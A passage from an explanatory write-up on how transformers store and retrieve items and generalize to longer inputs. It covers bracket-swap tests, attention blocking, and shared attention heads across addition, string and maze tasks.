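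Swapping stored contents tests whether each item has its own record. After `([{`, the closers should be `}`, `]` and `)`. If a researcher replaces only the record of `[` with a record of `(`, the closers should become `}`, `)` and `)`. A change in the first or last closer would mean the swap had disturbed other records. Wu and colleagues made this kind of swap for variables and digits. Making it at depths not seen in training would show whether the same code works there. It would not work there if the model kept a separate count for each depth.

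A successful swap would be consistent with either a stack or repeated retrieval. To tell these apart, the researcher could let the model read the openers, then block attention to them when it reaches the closers. A model that has to look back at the opener would fail, while one that carries a separate record forward could still answer correctly. Pythia-1B seems to do some of both, so large models may give a mixed result.

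### Do the same heads serve new tasks?

A reusable operation should also be useful for more than one task. Cai and colleagues tested this by training transformers with six layers and six heads per layer on two or more related tasks at once, with short examples of one task and longer examples of the others. In one experiment, they trained a model to add numbers of up to 16 digits. They also trained it on two parts of addition with numbers of up to 32 digits. One was adding each pair of digits while ignoring carries, and the other was marking where carries occur.

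Models trained only on addition didn't generalize beyond the training length. When models were also trained on the longer partner tasks, the best runs generalized on addition to about the length of those tasks. The same happened with copying strings, reversing strings while swapping upper and lower case, and finding paths through mazes.

Practice with longer inputs, including their positions, wasn't enough, so what the model learned from the related task must have mattered. Cai and colleagues tested this by pairing addition with an unrelated task in the same format, in which the model copied the first number. Addition didn't extend to longer inputs, and pairing copying with reversing didn't help either.

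To look for parts that tasks share, Cai and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task, which mapped which of the 36 heads each task needed. During training, the maps for related tasks usually became more alike as a short task, such as addition, came closer to matching its partner on long inputs. Comparing attention patterns showed the same trend for arithmetic but not for strings, perhaps because a head can perform the same function while attending to different places.

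This is a correlation, and two tasks could use the same heads for different operations. A stronger test would be to continue training on the longer partner task alone, updating only the shared heads. If the model could then solve longer addition problems than before without further training on addition, the two tasks would very probably be using the same operation.

Addition stayed poor beyond 32 digits, where the partner tasks had no training examples either. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy rose and fell during training and varied across five runs that differed only in their starting weights. Sharing an operation can evidently widen the range of inputs on which a model uses it, but not without limit.

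Training on ordinary language seems to provide some of the same benefit. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, from different points in its original training on text and code, and trained each one on short additions and small mazes. Later versions did better on longer additions and larger mazes, even though the symbols for places in the maze were new to them. Removing heads or swapping contents in these models would show whether the learning from text that helped with both tasks includes a way of storing and fetching items.
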